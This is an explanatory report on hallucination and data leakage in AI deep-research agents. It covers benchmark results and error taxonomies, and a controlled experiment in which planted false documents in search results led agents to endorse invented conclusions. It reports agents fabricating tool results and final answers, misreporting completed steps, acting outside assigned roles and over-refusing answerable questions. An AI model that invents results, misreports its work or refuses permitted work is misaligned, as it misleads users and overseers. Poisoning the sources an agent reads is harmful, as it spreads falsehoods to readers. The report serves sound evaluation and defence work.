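# Hallucination and information leakage in AI research agents

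## What is a research agent, and what counts as hallucination or leakage?

A research agent is an AI system that plans, searches, reads and writes over many steps to answer a question or produce a piece of research. Companies mostly sell this as "deep research". The agent is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more text. Software connects the model to tools such as a search engine and a page reader. According to *SearchArt* (2026), a conventional chatbot answers mainly from what its model retained from training, while a research agent keeps going back to outside sources as it works. A run is everything the agent does on one task, from the first plan to the final text.

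In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) distinguish deep search, which looks for particular facts, from deep research, which combines many sources into a long report. They model both with the same three actions: sending a query to a search engine, opening a web page, and stopping.

Research agents are prone to two failures that researchers call hallucination and leakage. An agent hallucinates when it states something its evidence does not support, and it leaks when it exposes private material that its user entrusted to it. Different research groups count different things under each term, so a measured rate means little unless the reader knows what the group counted.

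### The products

Google launched the first of the main products on 11 December 2024. In *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*, Citron (2024) described a feature for paying subscribers that drew up a research plan, waited for the user to revise or approve it, searched the web repeatedly for some minutes and returned a report with links. His suggested uses included a competitor analysis for a new business. OpenAI followed on 2 February 2025. In *Introducing deep research* (2025), the company said a run took 5 to 30 minutes and warned that the system could hallucinate facts and might struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour. Subscribers to the most expensive plan got access first, and free users had it by April.

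These early versions read the open web and, in OpenAI's case, files that the user uploaded. Later agents could also read workplace data. This was the important change for leakage, because an agent that reads only public pages can reveal little except the user's question. In March 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced Researcher, an agent that reads a worker's emails, meetings, files and chats as well as the web. In April, Anthropic's *Claude takes research to new places* (2025) introduced a research mode and a connection to Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Docs. In its first example, a marketing team gathers competitive intelligence from the web while the agent retrieves internal strategy documents. In February 2026, OpenAI let its own agent use more outside apps. Two months later, *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) presented two Google agents that developers can use with the web,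 private data or both.

In October 2026 the podcast network TWiT compared the research modes of the big AI apps, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity, in *Is AI Deep Research Worth the Wait?* Microsoft still offers Researcher inside its office software, where it can now also run on Anthropic's models. Smaller, freely available systems include GPT Researcher and LangChain's Local Deep Researcher, which people can run on their own machines (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025, *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*).

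### One run, step by step

A hypothetical company makes electric cargo bikes and wants to enter the Dutch market. A product manager asks a research agent how many such bikes Dutch businesses buy, who leads the market and what price the company should charge. She gives the agent access to the web and to a project folder that contains last year's sales, the cost of building one bike, a memo that sets the launch for March, and notes on confidential talks to buy a chain of dealers in Utrecht.

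The agent may ask her a clarifying question or two. Then it writes a plan that breaks the request into smaller questions about market size, competitors, prices, and the company's own costs. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) treats this step as the foundation of the run, since the smaller questions guide everything the agent later looks for.

For each of them, the agent writes a search query. The search engine returns a ranked list of pages, with a title, web address and short extract for each. The agent fetches the full text of the pages that look useful, or relies on the extract alone, and it opens the company's files in much the same way. It takes notes on this material and checks whether they cover the question. If, for example, the Dutch trade association publishes sales of all cargo bikes but no separate figure for businesses, the agent searches again in narrower terms, reads more and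 adds to its notes. When the coverage looks sufficient, it writes the report and adds citations.

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, describe this as a repeated loop of planning, searching and summarising, with the final report as the last summary. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) divides the loop into planning, searching, reading, analysing and synthesising. It distinguishes searching and reading, which bring in outside evidence, from the other three actions, which produce the agent's own text. The agent stores that text alongside the evidence and works from both. When it writes about the Dutch market, it therefore draws partly on the trade association and partly on its own earlier notes, so an error in a note can spread to later steps.

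The following table marks the weak points of the cargo-bike run.

| Step | Where content can be invented | Where private material can leave | Where a person can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and files | Nowhere yet | The AI provider receives the question and the files the agent opens | Choosing which folders to connect |
| Plan | The plan assumes something untrue, or drops the words "Dutch businesses" | The plan may repeat confidential details to the AI provider | Reading and editing the plan |
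| Search | A query takes an unproven fact for granted | The query text goes to a search service | Following progress, though too late for queries already sent |
| Reading | The agent infers a page's content from the extract | The website and the network operator can see the visit | Opening the same page |
| Notes | A forecast turns into a measured figure | Private and public facts now sit side by side, ready for the next query | Comparing notes with pages, if the product shows them |
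| Report | The model fills a gap from its training, or cites the wrong page | The text carries costs or deal talks to its readers | Checking citations and removing confidential passages |

In a human check, a person examines the plan, the intermediate notes or the finished text before anyone uses it. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, a user can change the plan before the run starts, follow its progress, interrupt it, and afterwards review the sources and an activity history. Much of this is optional. At the 2025 launch, OpenAI told users they could step away and wait for a notification, and Haas and Tadepalli propose a nightly automatic job that has due diligence reports ready for analysts by morning. With that arrangement, the first person to check any of the work may be the reader of the finished text.

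This can still be early enough to correct a hallucination, because an editor can delete a wrong figure. A leak is harder to repair, since no later check can retrieve the words "Utrecht dealer chain acquisition" once they have gone to a search engine. Approving the plan also offers limited protection against leaks, because the agent writes many of its queries only after it has read the first pages and files.

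### False, unsupported, fabricated, misattributed

The usual unit for counting hallucinations is the claim, the smallest statement in a text that a reader can check on its own. "Dutch businesses bought 9,000 electric cargo bikes last year, a third of them from one maker" contains two claims, and one can be true and the other false. A long report can contain hundreds of claims, so the share of reports with at least one wrong claim can be much higher than the share of claims that are wrong.

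Hallucination is content that an AI presents as fact although it is false or its evidence does not support it. A claim is true if it matches the world and supported if it matches what the agent read, so it can be one without the other. If a trade website misprints a sales total and the agent copies it faithfully, the claim is false but supported, and a checker who only compares the report with its source will find nothing wrong. If the model supplies the standard Dutch rate of value-added tax, 21 per cent, from its training and no page or file in the run mentions the tax, the claim is true but unsupported.

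Yu and colleagues use the term "synthesis hallucination" for claims in a report that the retrieved evidence does not support, typically where the agent fills a gap from the model's stored knowledge to complete a required structure. Under this definition, the tax rate in the second case counts as a hallucination even if it is correct. That seems harsh on common knowledge, and it raises the totals. The argument for strictness is that the same process also produces wrong figures, which look identical to correct ones on the page, and readers of a sourced report expect its sources to support its claims.

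Unsupported claims can be further divided into fabrication and misattribution. Fabrication is a claim, result or source that nothing the agent retrieved or did supports. For example, the cargo-bike report might state that the market leader's average price is €5,400 when no page or file in the run gives any price for that firm, or it might cite a web address that never existed. Misattribution is a claim tied to a source that does not support it, whether or not another source does. The report might cite the trade association for its claim that the Netherlands has 140 specialist dealers, when the association's page has no such count and the figure appears in a news article that the agent read but did not cite. An editor could repair this error by finding the article and citing it instead.

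Zhan and colleagues turn this into a procedure. They first compare each cited claim in the report with the page it cites. If the page does not support the claim, they widen the comparison to everything the agent retrieved. Support found there makes the claim a misattribution, and a second failure makes it a fabrication. Claims in the intermediate notes often have no citation, so for these the first comparison already covers the whole retrieval history. The second asks whether the note is consistent with claims that have already passed, because some notes are only reflections on earlier findings. The resulting score is

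(fabricated claims + misattributed claims) ÷ all claims.

An invented claim that cites a real but irrelevant page fits both definitions, but the procedure counts it only as fabrication. "Everything the agent retrieved" means everything in the record of the run. For commercial products, the team had to reconstruct that record from what the web interface displayed, so a supported claim could look fabricated if the interface left out the page the agent used.

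The same paper defines hallucination more broadly than most readers would expect. It includes plans that ignore one of the user's conditions, and cases where the agent retrieved relevant evidence but made too little use of it. These are faults, but a report that overlooks a good source doesn't necessarily say anything false. It is better to count them separately from invented content when comparing figures from different groups.

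### Leakage as a wrong recipient

Information leakage occurs when private material reaches someone who should not have it. Most of the difficulty is in deciding who that is. For example, a bike company's finance director can be told how much a bike costs to build, but a rival should not be.

The usual starting point for defining leakage is the theory of contextual integrity, which the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). It holds that information remains subject to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes those norms with five parameters: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is, and the condition on which it passes (the "transmission principle"), such as "in confidence" or "with consent".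 Changing one parameter can make a proper flow improper, as when a priest repeats a confession to a third party. Privacy in this sense is different from secrecy. For example, clients expect lawyers to share their own educational credentials, and nobody loses privacy when they do.

In the cargo-bike run, the finance director shared the notes on the dealer talks in confidence, by putting them in the project team's folder. The agent can read them to advise that team on price without breaking the norms under which they were shared. Putting the dealer chain's name into a web search does break those norms, because it sends the name to a new recipient, even though nobody has broken into anything.

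Nissenbaum wrote about personal information, but much of what a market report could leak is about a company. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applies her theory to the workplace. For each task, it divides the entries an agent retrieves into those the agent needs to pass on and those that would breach a norm if disclosed to that recipient. The cost sheet belongs in the first group when the report goes to management, but in the second when a version goes to Dutch dealers.

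*PrivacyFlow* (2026) gives a more formal version, in which each sensitive fact has a set of permitted recipients and disclosure to anyone else is a failure. Sometimes the agent passes on the fact itself, gives more detail than the task requires, or uses a channel that reaches too many people, such as a group thread. The failure is hardest to detect when the agent leaves the fact out but discloses enough related information for the recipient to work it out. Nissenbaum retells an old example from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest mentions that the first person who ever confessed to him had committed a murder, and later a guest at the same party says that he was the priest's first confessor. Together, the remarks identify the guest as the murderer, though neither does alone. Privacy researchers call this the mosaic effect.

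Applying contextual integrity to agents is not straightforward. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent can turn one instruction into actions across several services, and that the relevant norms may be hard to identify in advance. For example, the bike company has probably never decided whether a search engine may learn of its interest in Utrecht. Anyone who wants to measure leakage has to settle such questions first. Whether the theory needs revision or replacement remains in dispute.

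A run like this one has five possible recipients:

- The search provider receives the wording of each query, and searches alone can reveal a secret.
- The network operator, such as an internet provider or an office IT department, can see which sites a locally run agent contacts, in what order and when. Jeong and colleagues assume that encryption hides the queries and the contents of the pages.
- Each website sees requests for its own pages. One of those sites may belong to a competitor.
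- The AI provider receives the question, the files the agent opens and the drafts, if the agent runs on the provider's servers. OpenAI applies the same retention and training settings to deep research as to ordinary ChatGPT conversations.
- The reader of the report receives whatever the text contains, and can forward it. OpenAI advises users to re-check citations and remove sensitive information before they share a report externally.

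The first four are observers, which means they can see part of the agent's activity whether or not they ever see the report. Any of the five can be a proper recipient of some information. For example, the bike company's contract with its AI provider may allow the provider to process confidential files, in which case the agent can properly send it the notes on the dealer talks. That permission does not automatically extend to the search service that the agent queries next.

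## How does invented content arise and spread during a research run?

Invented content begins with the agent's language model, which tends to produce an answer even when it lacks the information for one. This can happen at many points in a research run, from the plan to the final report, and one invention can lead to others.

### Why a model guesses

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researchers trace such guesses to both pretraining and post-training.

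In the first phase, pretraining, the model learns to imitate a vast body of text. Spelling follows patterns that it can learn, but a stranger's birthday does not follow from anything else. If the text mentions that birthday once or not at all, the model has little basis for telling the right date from the 364 wrong ones, though it has learned that sentences about birthdays contain dates. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. They prove that

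error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − correction terms.

The correction terms are small when there are far more wrong answers than right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. As a rule of thumb for arbitrary facts, the result implies that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after pretraining. The proof assumes error-free training text, and the team expects higher error rates from real text.

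A model could avoid these errors by admitting ignorance, and the second phase, post-training, should teach it to. But developers judge models by benchmarks, most of which give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than for an answer of fair quality that contained hallucinations.

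Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in each question. A correct answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns none, but a wrong answer now costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model whose chance of being right is p, answering is worth on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. An error costs 1 point when t is 0.5, and 9 points when t is 0.9. A model that is 80 per cent sure should therefore answer under the lower threshold, where it can expect to gain 0.6 points, and decline under the higher one, where it can expect to lose 1. Kalai and colleagues want this scoring in the mainstream benchmarks. They doubt that extra hallucination tests would help much while a model that admits ignorance keeps losing on all the others.

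This argument shows what the tests reward, but not how much of the guessing they cause. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a causal test, with experiments that rewarded models during training for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

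Agents that can search still have an incentive to guess, because a right-or-wrong test rewards guessing when a search fails to settle the question. Such tests are also common for research agents. GAIA and BrowseComp, two sets of short-answer questions, both score agents by accuracy.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes AA-Omniscience, a test of 3,000 open questions that measures how often a model guesses. The guessing rate is the share of questions answered wrongly, rather than declined, among those the model fails to answer correctly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on the overall test, which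 also scores accuracy. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported guessing rates of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

GPT-6.2 Astra also had the second-highest accuracy on the same questions, so a well-informed model can still guess at most of what it does not know. The guessing rate is a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a model that answered 60 per cent correctly and guessed on 59 per cent of the rest would give wrong answers to about 24 per cent of all questions. These figures measure how a model handles gaps in its recall of facts, not the share of false claims in a research report, where the agent can look things up.

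Artificial Analysis already applies part of the remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose. Its combined AA-Omniscience score deducts points for wrong answers but not for refusals. In the company's general ranking of models, the hallucination rate counts for 5 per cent of the total and accuracy on the same questions counts for 10 per cent.

### How each stage can fail

A plan can leave out one of the user's conditions. In the cargo-bike run, the plan might replace the question about purchases by Dutch businesses with one about the whole Dutch cargo-bike market. The report would then answer the wrong question, even if every later claim were true and correctly cited. A plan can also contain invented content. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) shows a run in which the agent mismatched three labelled regions in its first step, then passed the wrong regions to a calculation, which returned a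 wrong answer.

When a search or another tool fails, the model can invent the missing result. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from simulated industrial maintenance, where several agents share a task. The user asked whether the water flow in a cooling machine, Chiller 6, had shown any anomalies in one week of April 2020. One agent downloaded the sensor data and confirmed that it included the water flow. Another ran the anomaly detector, which returned nothing. The agent responsible for the summary then told the user that the detector had found anomalies, and someone who read only that answer would have had no reason to doubt it.

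Research agents can make up an answer when their searches don't find one. Zhan and colleagues analyzed runs in which an agent had made no detectable error but had not found the answer. In these runs, an open-source agent from Salesforce tended to decline to answer, while the commercial agents often invented a final answer.

Even when the search succeeds, the agent's summary can add to or distort what a page says. If an article says that businesses could buy 9,000 cargo bikes next year, the agent's note might say that they bought 9,000. For the rest of the run, the note looks like a finding. Zhan and colleagues found that fabrication in these intermediate summaries was the most common origin of wrong final answers for most of the agents they tested. An accurate summary of a false web page also introduces a falsehood, but that error comes from the source.

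The agent can also overlook good evidence. It may retrieve the trade association's table of business purchases but base its estimate on an older news article. The model may then fill the resulting gap from memory.

Finally, a later step can build on an earlier error, which is called propagation. Suppose a note wrongly states that Dutch businesses bought fewer cargo bikes last year. The agent may then search for reasons for the decline and find pages about weak demand that seem to confirm it. Propagation makes an early error more harmful than a late one.

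### Do small errors compound?

A simple calculation makes long runs look very unreliable. If a run has 20 steps and each is 98 per cent reliable, the chance that all of them succeed is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

A third of such runs would therefore contain at least one error, and with 50 steps the share would rise to almost two thirds. The calculation shows how small risks add up over a long run, but it is a poor prediction because it assumes that each step fails independently and that no error is ever repaired.

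In practice errors are correlated, because some questions are much harder than others. Suppose nine questions in ten cause no errors, and each step on the tenth is 80 per cent reliable. The average reliability per step is still 98 per cent, but about 90 per cent of runs are now free of error, and the errors are concentrated in the remaining tenth.

Inherited errors also distort reliability estimates. If one bad note at step 3 spoils steps 4, 9 and 15, a count of bad steps gives four errors, though all of them come from that note. Multiplying a per-step reliability based on such counts over 20 steps overstates the number of runs with an error and hides how badly an affected run can go wrong.

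Agents also sometimes correct themselves. If the agent in the simple calculation caught half of its errors before they did any harm, its effective reliability would be 99 per cent per step, and about 82 per cent of runs would succeed. An uncorrected error may also concern a detail that never reaches the report. Measuring the size of each effect requires a record of the whole run.

### Measuring whole runs: DeepHalluBench

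Zhan and colleagues built a set of 100 test questions, DeepHalluBench, and used it to examine six research agents from the first plan to the final report. They sort the failures into four types, whose initials spell PING:

- **Propagation:** an action builds on something the agent hallucinated earlier.
- **Intent:** the agent strays from the question or neglects one of its conditions.
- **Noise-induced:** the agent retrieves useful evidence but neglects it in favour of less useful material.
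- **Grounding:** a claim is fabricated or misattributed.

To count these failures, a language model splits each run's question into separate conditions, its plans into single actions, and its notes and report into single claims. For example, "Meta has roles in Menlo Park and Seattle" becomes two claims. A search for issues "that have the specified label" stays one action, because removing the condition would change what the agent is looking for. A second pass replaces words like "it" and "this" with names, so that a checker can judge each piece on its own. The 20 runs that the team examined by hand averaged about 155 actions and 286 claims each.

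The instructions also exclude statements with words such as "may" or "likely", so a guess is counted only if the agent states it without hedging.

Grounding is the share of claims that are fabricated or misattributed, by the procedure described in the previous section. The formula for propagation uses actions instead:

actions built on earlier hallucinated content ÷ all actions.

The intent score combines the share of actions that stray from the question with the share of conditions that no action addresses. To score noise, the software groups similar passages and ranks the groups by relevance. It adds a penalty for each group the agent ignored, and the penalty is higher if the group is large, ranks highly and the agent used many lower-ranked groups instead. The resulting score is between 0 and 1.

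The table gives results for five commercial agents and Salesforce's open-source agent. The team identifies the commercial products by their 2025 announcements, so the figures do not apply to late-2026 models.

| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Noise score | Actions that stray | Neglected conditions | Actions built on a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 | 0.4% | 18.8% | 1.1% |
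| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 | 3.9% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 | 3.1% | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 | not visible | not visible | not visible |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 | 2.2% | 28.5% | 0.9% |

No agent did best on every measure. OpenAI's agent had the lowest rate of misattribution and covered the user's conditions most fully, but it fabricated more than any agent except Grok. Salesforce's agent neglected the least evidence, perhaps because it retrieved less, and its citations were the worst. The differences in fabrication look less important when fabricated and misattributed claims are added together. The total is between 22 and 23 per cent for Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity and Qwen, about 28 per cent for Grok and 32 per cent for Salesforce.

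These percentages cover the notes as well as the report, so they can include errors that the agent later dropped. They do not measure the share of bad claims in the finished text.

The team also chose questions that provoke hallucination, so these rates are useful for comparing agents under difficult conditions, but not for estimating how often an ordinary report goes wrong. It started with 322 candidates from three existing test sets and had two other open-source agents research all of them. It then kept the 25 questions from each set with the highest average hallucination scores and added 25 questions that have no answer, for a total of 100.

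The checking software also makes mistakes. On two standard collections of claims with known labels, it correctly judged 95 per cent of general claims and 87 per cent of scientific ones, so a gap of one or two points between agents means little. The judging model is instructed to accept doubtful claims, which should push the grounding rates down. Two annotators also audited the 20 runs and used what they found to improve the software over three rounds. The share of units with a discrepancy fell from 71 to about 4 per cent. The 4 per cent figure is probably optimistic for new material, since the annotators appear to have improved and tested the software on the same 20 runs.

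### Questions without an answer

Half of DeepHalluBench's 100 questions call for short answers, which show more directly whether an agent will admit that it can't find an answer. Of these 50 questions, 25 have an answer. The team altered the other 25, for example by changing a date or a person's attributes, until nothing satisfied all the conditions. It spent about half an hour on each to confirm that it had no answer. The team ran every question twice and gave credit if either run was correct.

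| Agent | Correct on the 25 answerable questions | Correctly declined on the 25 unanswerable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 7 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 8 |
| Qwen | 0 | 18 |
| Grok | 6 | 2 |
| Salesforce | 0 | 20 |

Gemini identified none of the unanswerable questions. Salesforce and Qwen identified most of them but answered none of the answerable ones. Zhan and colleagues describe Gemini and Grok as over-confident, Salesforce and Qwen as over-cautious, and only OpenAI and Perplexity as able to distinguish the two kinds of question.

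The overall refusal rates cast doubt on some of these results. Salesforce's agent reported no answer for 80 per cent of all 50 questions, so it must have refused about as often when an answer existed as when none did. Its high score on the unanswerable questions shows only that it usually refuses. Perplexity declined 42 per cent of all the questions but only 32 per cent of the unanswerable ones, which implies that it refused answerable questions more often. The evidence that it could tell the two kinds apart is therefore weak. OpenAI's agent showed some ability to distinguish them, but it got fewer than a third of either kind right.

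These results also illustrate the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe. On a benchmark with only the 25 answerable questions, Gemini would beat Salesforce by three points to zero, and the scores would not show that Gemini fails to recognise impossible questions.

### Early and repeated evidence

Zhan and colleagues also report two biases in which evidence the agents used. One is that agents used far fewer passages from the later stages of a run than from the beginning, even where later searches found more relevant pages. The team calls this the anchor effect and suggests that the first findings fill the model's attention. Another possible reason is that an agent needs less new evidence once it has covered most of the question.

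The agents also preferred evidence that appeared repeatedly. Among the most relevant quarter of the passage groups, they ignored 84 per cent of the small groups and 74 per cent of the large ones, and each of the six agents ignored small groups more often. In the cargo-bike run, an agent with this habit might rely on a market forecast that ten news sites had copied and overlook the only page with actual sales figures.

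Part of this difference may come from how the groups are counted. A group counts as used as soon as the software matches any one of its passages to a supported claim, so a group of four passages has four times as many chances to count as a single passage. Large groups would look favoured even if the agent picked passages at random. Trusting repeated evidence is also not always wrong, since agreement between independent sources is a good reason to believe something.

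The team argues that these patterns come from how the agents work and that more retrieval alone will not fix them. To test this, the team replaced GPT-4o with the stronger GPT-5 in Salesforce's agent, and the patterns hardly changed. That result supports the argument, but the test covered only one agent and 20 questions.

### Is propagation a major cause?

Zhan and colleagues name propagation and these biases as the two main causes of failure, and compare propagation to falling dominoes. In their measurements, however, propagation affected only 0.2 to 1.8 per cent of actions.

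Long runs are part of the explanation. If the tested runs had about 155 actions each, like those in the audit, these rates would mean between one affected action every three runs and almost three per run. Propagation can do harm even at these low rates, because one misdirected search can spoil a report.

The argument for a domino effect rests mainly on a different analysis, which the team could carry out for only three agents. They linked each hallucination, whether a claim or an action, to later ones that followed from it. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57 per cent of the errors that started a chain occurred in the first third of the run. But some concentration at the start is expected, because an early error has more later steps in which to reappear. A false claim that the agent merely repeats in its report could also count as a link, although repeating an error is less serious than making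 a new one.

The team also had a language model read each failed run on the short-answer questions and identify the earliest error that led to the wrong answer, ignoring errors the agent later corrected. The resulting explanations are plausible, but nobody tested them by fixing the error and continuing the run. The evidence shows that early errors can persist, but how many reports fail because of them is unknown.

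### Finding the step at fault

Liu and colleagues define the cause of a failure as the earliest step that, if corrected before the run continued, would turn the wrong final answer into the right one. In practice, ten annotators identified this step by judgement, comparing each run with worked solutions and tracing the error back. Before discussing their differences, they agreed in 99 per cent of cases on whether a run had failed, but in only 78 per cent on which step was responsible.

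The AgentHallu collection contains 693 runs from seven agent systems, most of them based on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. The average run had 7.6 steps, and 443 runs ended in a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues sort the errors into five categories: planning, retrieval, reasoning, tool use, and wrong information from the user. They divide these into 14 narrower types, such as inaccurate search queries and summaries that misrepresent their source.

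They then asked 13 models to find the faulty step. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found it in 41.1 per cent of the failed runs, compared with 8.7 per cent for random guessing. It found 64 per cent of reasoning errors but only 15 per cent of tool-use errors. The five commercial models averaged 11.6 per cent on tool-use errors, which are probably harder to find because the text of a run may not show what a tool should have returned.

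GPT-5 also had more trouble finding the faulty step in longer runs. It succeeded in 40 per cent of runs with up to five steps and 24 per cent of those with 11 or more. Reading each run one step at a time raised its overall success rate from 33 to 43 per cent, but required more than three times as much text.

These scores probably understate what models can do on typical failures. Liu and colleagues removed every run on which four language models, all among the 13 later tested, fully agreed about the outcome and the faulty step. Newer models may also do better. On the other hand, a research run with 155 actions is much longer than a typical AgentHallu run.

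Badave and colleagues collected 225 runs in which groups of agents handled 42 simulated maintenance tasks, such as retrieving sensor data and writing work orders. Human reviewers found at least one hallucination in 153 (68.3 per cent) of the 224 runs with a complete label. The rate ranged from 52 to 81 per cent across six model configurations. These are percentages of runs, so they cannot be compared with the 10 to 15 per cent of claims that agents fabricated in DeepHalluBench.

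The reviewers also used a broad definition of hallucination, with five types:

| Type | What the agent does | Share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Skips a required step or claims to have completed it | 38.5% |
| Factual | Contradicts the data | 26.3% |
| Scope | Acts outside its assigned role | 19.8% |
| Logical | Draws a conclusion that does not follow | 8.5% |
| Referential | Refers to an earlier result or object that does not exist | 6.9% |

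Of the affected runs, 48.7 per cent showed several types of failure at once. The Chiller 6 answer contained both a procedural and a factual failure, because the agent treated the detection as complete and then reported a result it did not have. A checker that looked only for false facts would miss many of these failures. Some are closer to poor teamwork than to invention, such as when an agent breaks a rule by giving correct information outside its role.

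The reviewers found 63 hallucinations in the third task of a run, more than in any other, compared with 36 in the first and 9 in the eighth. Badave and colleagues suggest that the risk rises as material accumulates and falls as the remaining work narrows. But the counts are not adjusted for how many runs reached each task, so the decline may only reflect how few runs were that long.

A language model that judged the same runs found 92 per cent of those the reviewers had marked as hallucinated, but also flagged 36 of the 71 they considered clean. It was much worse at recognising the subtler types of hallucination, and correctly labelled only 3 of the 17 runs with references to things that did not exist. A simpler check, of whether the agent's reasoning was clear and justified, worked better. Hallucinations appeared in 9 per cent of the runs that passed it and 94 per cent of those that failed.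 Badave and colleagues propose using such checks as live monitors, but their data came from checks made at the end of each run, so it has not yet been shown that they would give a warning in time.

Human review of the whole record is slow. The maintenance runs took 8 to 12 minutes each to review. A single pass through the 20 research runs behind DeepHalluBench took 25 to 50 hours, or 75 to 150 minutes per run. At its launch, OpenAI's agent needed 5 to 30 minutes to complete a run.

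## What happens when an agent reads a false source?

An agent that reports its sources accurately can still mislead its reader if those sources are wrong. DeepHalluBench does not count these errors because it checks claims only against what the agent retrieved.

Swedish scientists have shown how easily chatbots repeat false information. According to ta3's *AI naletela na vymyslenú chorobu a rozdávala zdravotné rady* (2026), they invented a disease and published symptoms, scientific texts and a history for it online, and leading chatbots passed it on as health advice. The American Council on Science and Health's *Should you trust an AI doctor?* (2026) adds that the false material contained absurd clues, including a laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise, and that the disease also appeared in the scientific literature.

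### The MisKnow-Agent experiment

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (July 2026) tests research agents in the same way but under controlled conditions. The team took 100 research questions from DeepResearch Bench, an existing test set, and had the language model DeepSeek-V4 Pro invent one false conclusion for each. One question is how to model an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is unknown. The false conclusion is that a new setting in the chemistry program Gaussian 23 solves the problem, improves accuracy by at least 17.3 per cent and is already used by 92 per cent of the relevant research groups.

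The model then wrote documents supporting each conclusion. It wrote them in four forms (research paper, news article, blog and social media post) and attributed them to 15 made-up institutions, five each of high, medium and low authority. That makes 60 documents per question and 6,000 in all.

Five language models with web search judged whether each document's central claim was real or false. If any of them called it real, the generating model rewrote the document and all five judged it again. The team also removed poor-quality documents by hand, leaving 5,933. Separately, the researchers checked all 100 false conclusions against primary sources, official records and peer-reviewed literature, and all 100 passed. They accepted a conclusion as false only if an authoritative source contradicted it or a complete record showed that the thing it described did not exist; an unsuccessful web search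 was not enough.

The team tested two freely available agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three language models: DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. It mixed the false documents into the agents' search results without publishing anything online. It could not do this with Google's Gemini Deep Research, so it supplied the documents as local files and left the agent's web search on.

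The measure is the share of finished reports that endorse the false conclusion. A report that only mentions the conclusion, attributes it to someone or rejects it does not count. DeepSeek-V4 Pro classified the reports, and agreed with human reviewers on 99.7 per cent of a sample of 300.

### What made agents accept the false conclusion

Without a false document, none of the six combinations of agent and model ever reached the false conclusion. With one false document, an average of 54.7 per cent of reports endorsed that conclusion. The table shows how this share varied by condition. Except where noted, the agents could find up to three false documents in the form of papers from high-authority institutions.

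| Condition | Six open combinations (average) | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| One false document | 54.7% | 27% |
| Three | 61.0% | 54% |
| Five | 58.3% | 50–56% |
| High-authority institution | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low | 46.2% | 8% |
| Research paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post | 37.5% | 28% |
| Arrives at the start | 40.5% | – |
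| Arrives midway | 44.2% | – |
| Arrives just before writing | 85.5% | – |
| Top of the search results | 66.2% | – |
| Spread through them | 65.5% | – |
| Bottom | 64.5% | – |

The timing of the false documents mattered most. In the first condition, they were in the first list of search results, so the agent could still find other evidence that displaced them. In the second, they appeared midway through the research, and only if they matched one of the agent's searches. In the third, they were at the end of the last list, when the agent had only the writing left to do. Part of the gap between the second and third conditions may therefore reflect how often the agent saw the documents at all.

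The result seems to conflict with the anchor effect in DeepHalluBench, where agents used much less of what they found late in a run. The difference may be that most late search results add detail on a question the agent has largely covered, while these documents answered it outright.

The form of a document also strongly affected whether its conclusion was accepted. Acceptance rates differed by 23.5 percentage points between papers and social media posts, compared with 14.8 between high- and low-authority sources. Both cues were superficial, since every version of the document for a given question supported the same false conclusion. Authority mattered far more for Gemini, which accepted only 8 per cent of the conclusions from low-authority institutions. But its results are not directly comparable, because an agent may reasonably give more weight to files its user supplies than to pages it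 finds itself.

A document's place in the search results hardly mattered, so a search engine that ranks bad pages low probably does little to protect an agent that receives the whole list. The test used lists of about ten results and did not cover pages that the search engine leaves out.

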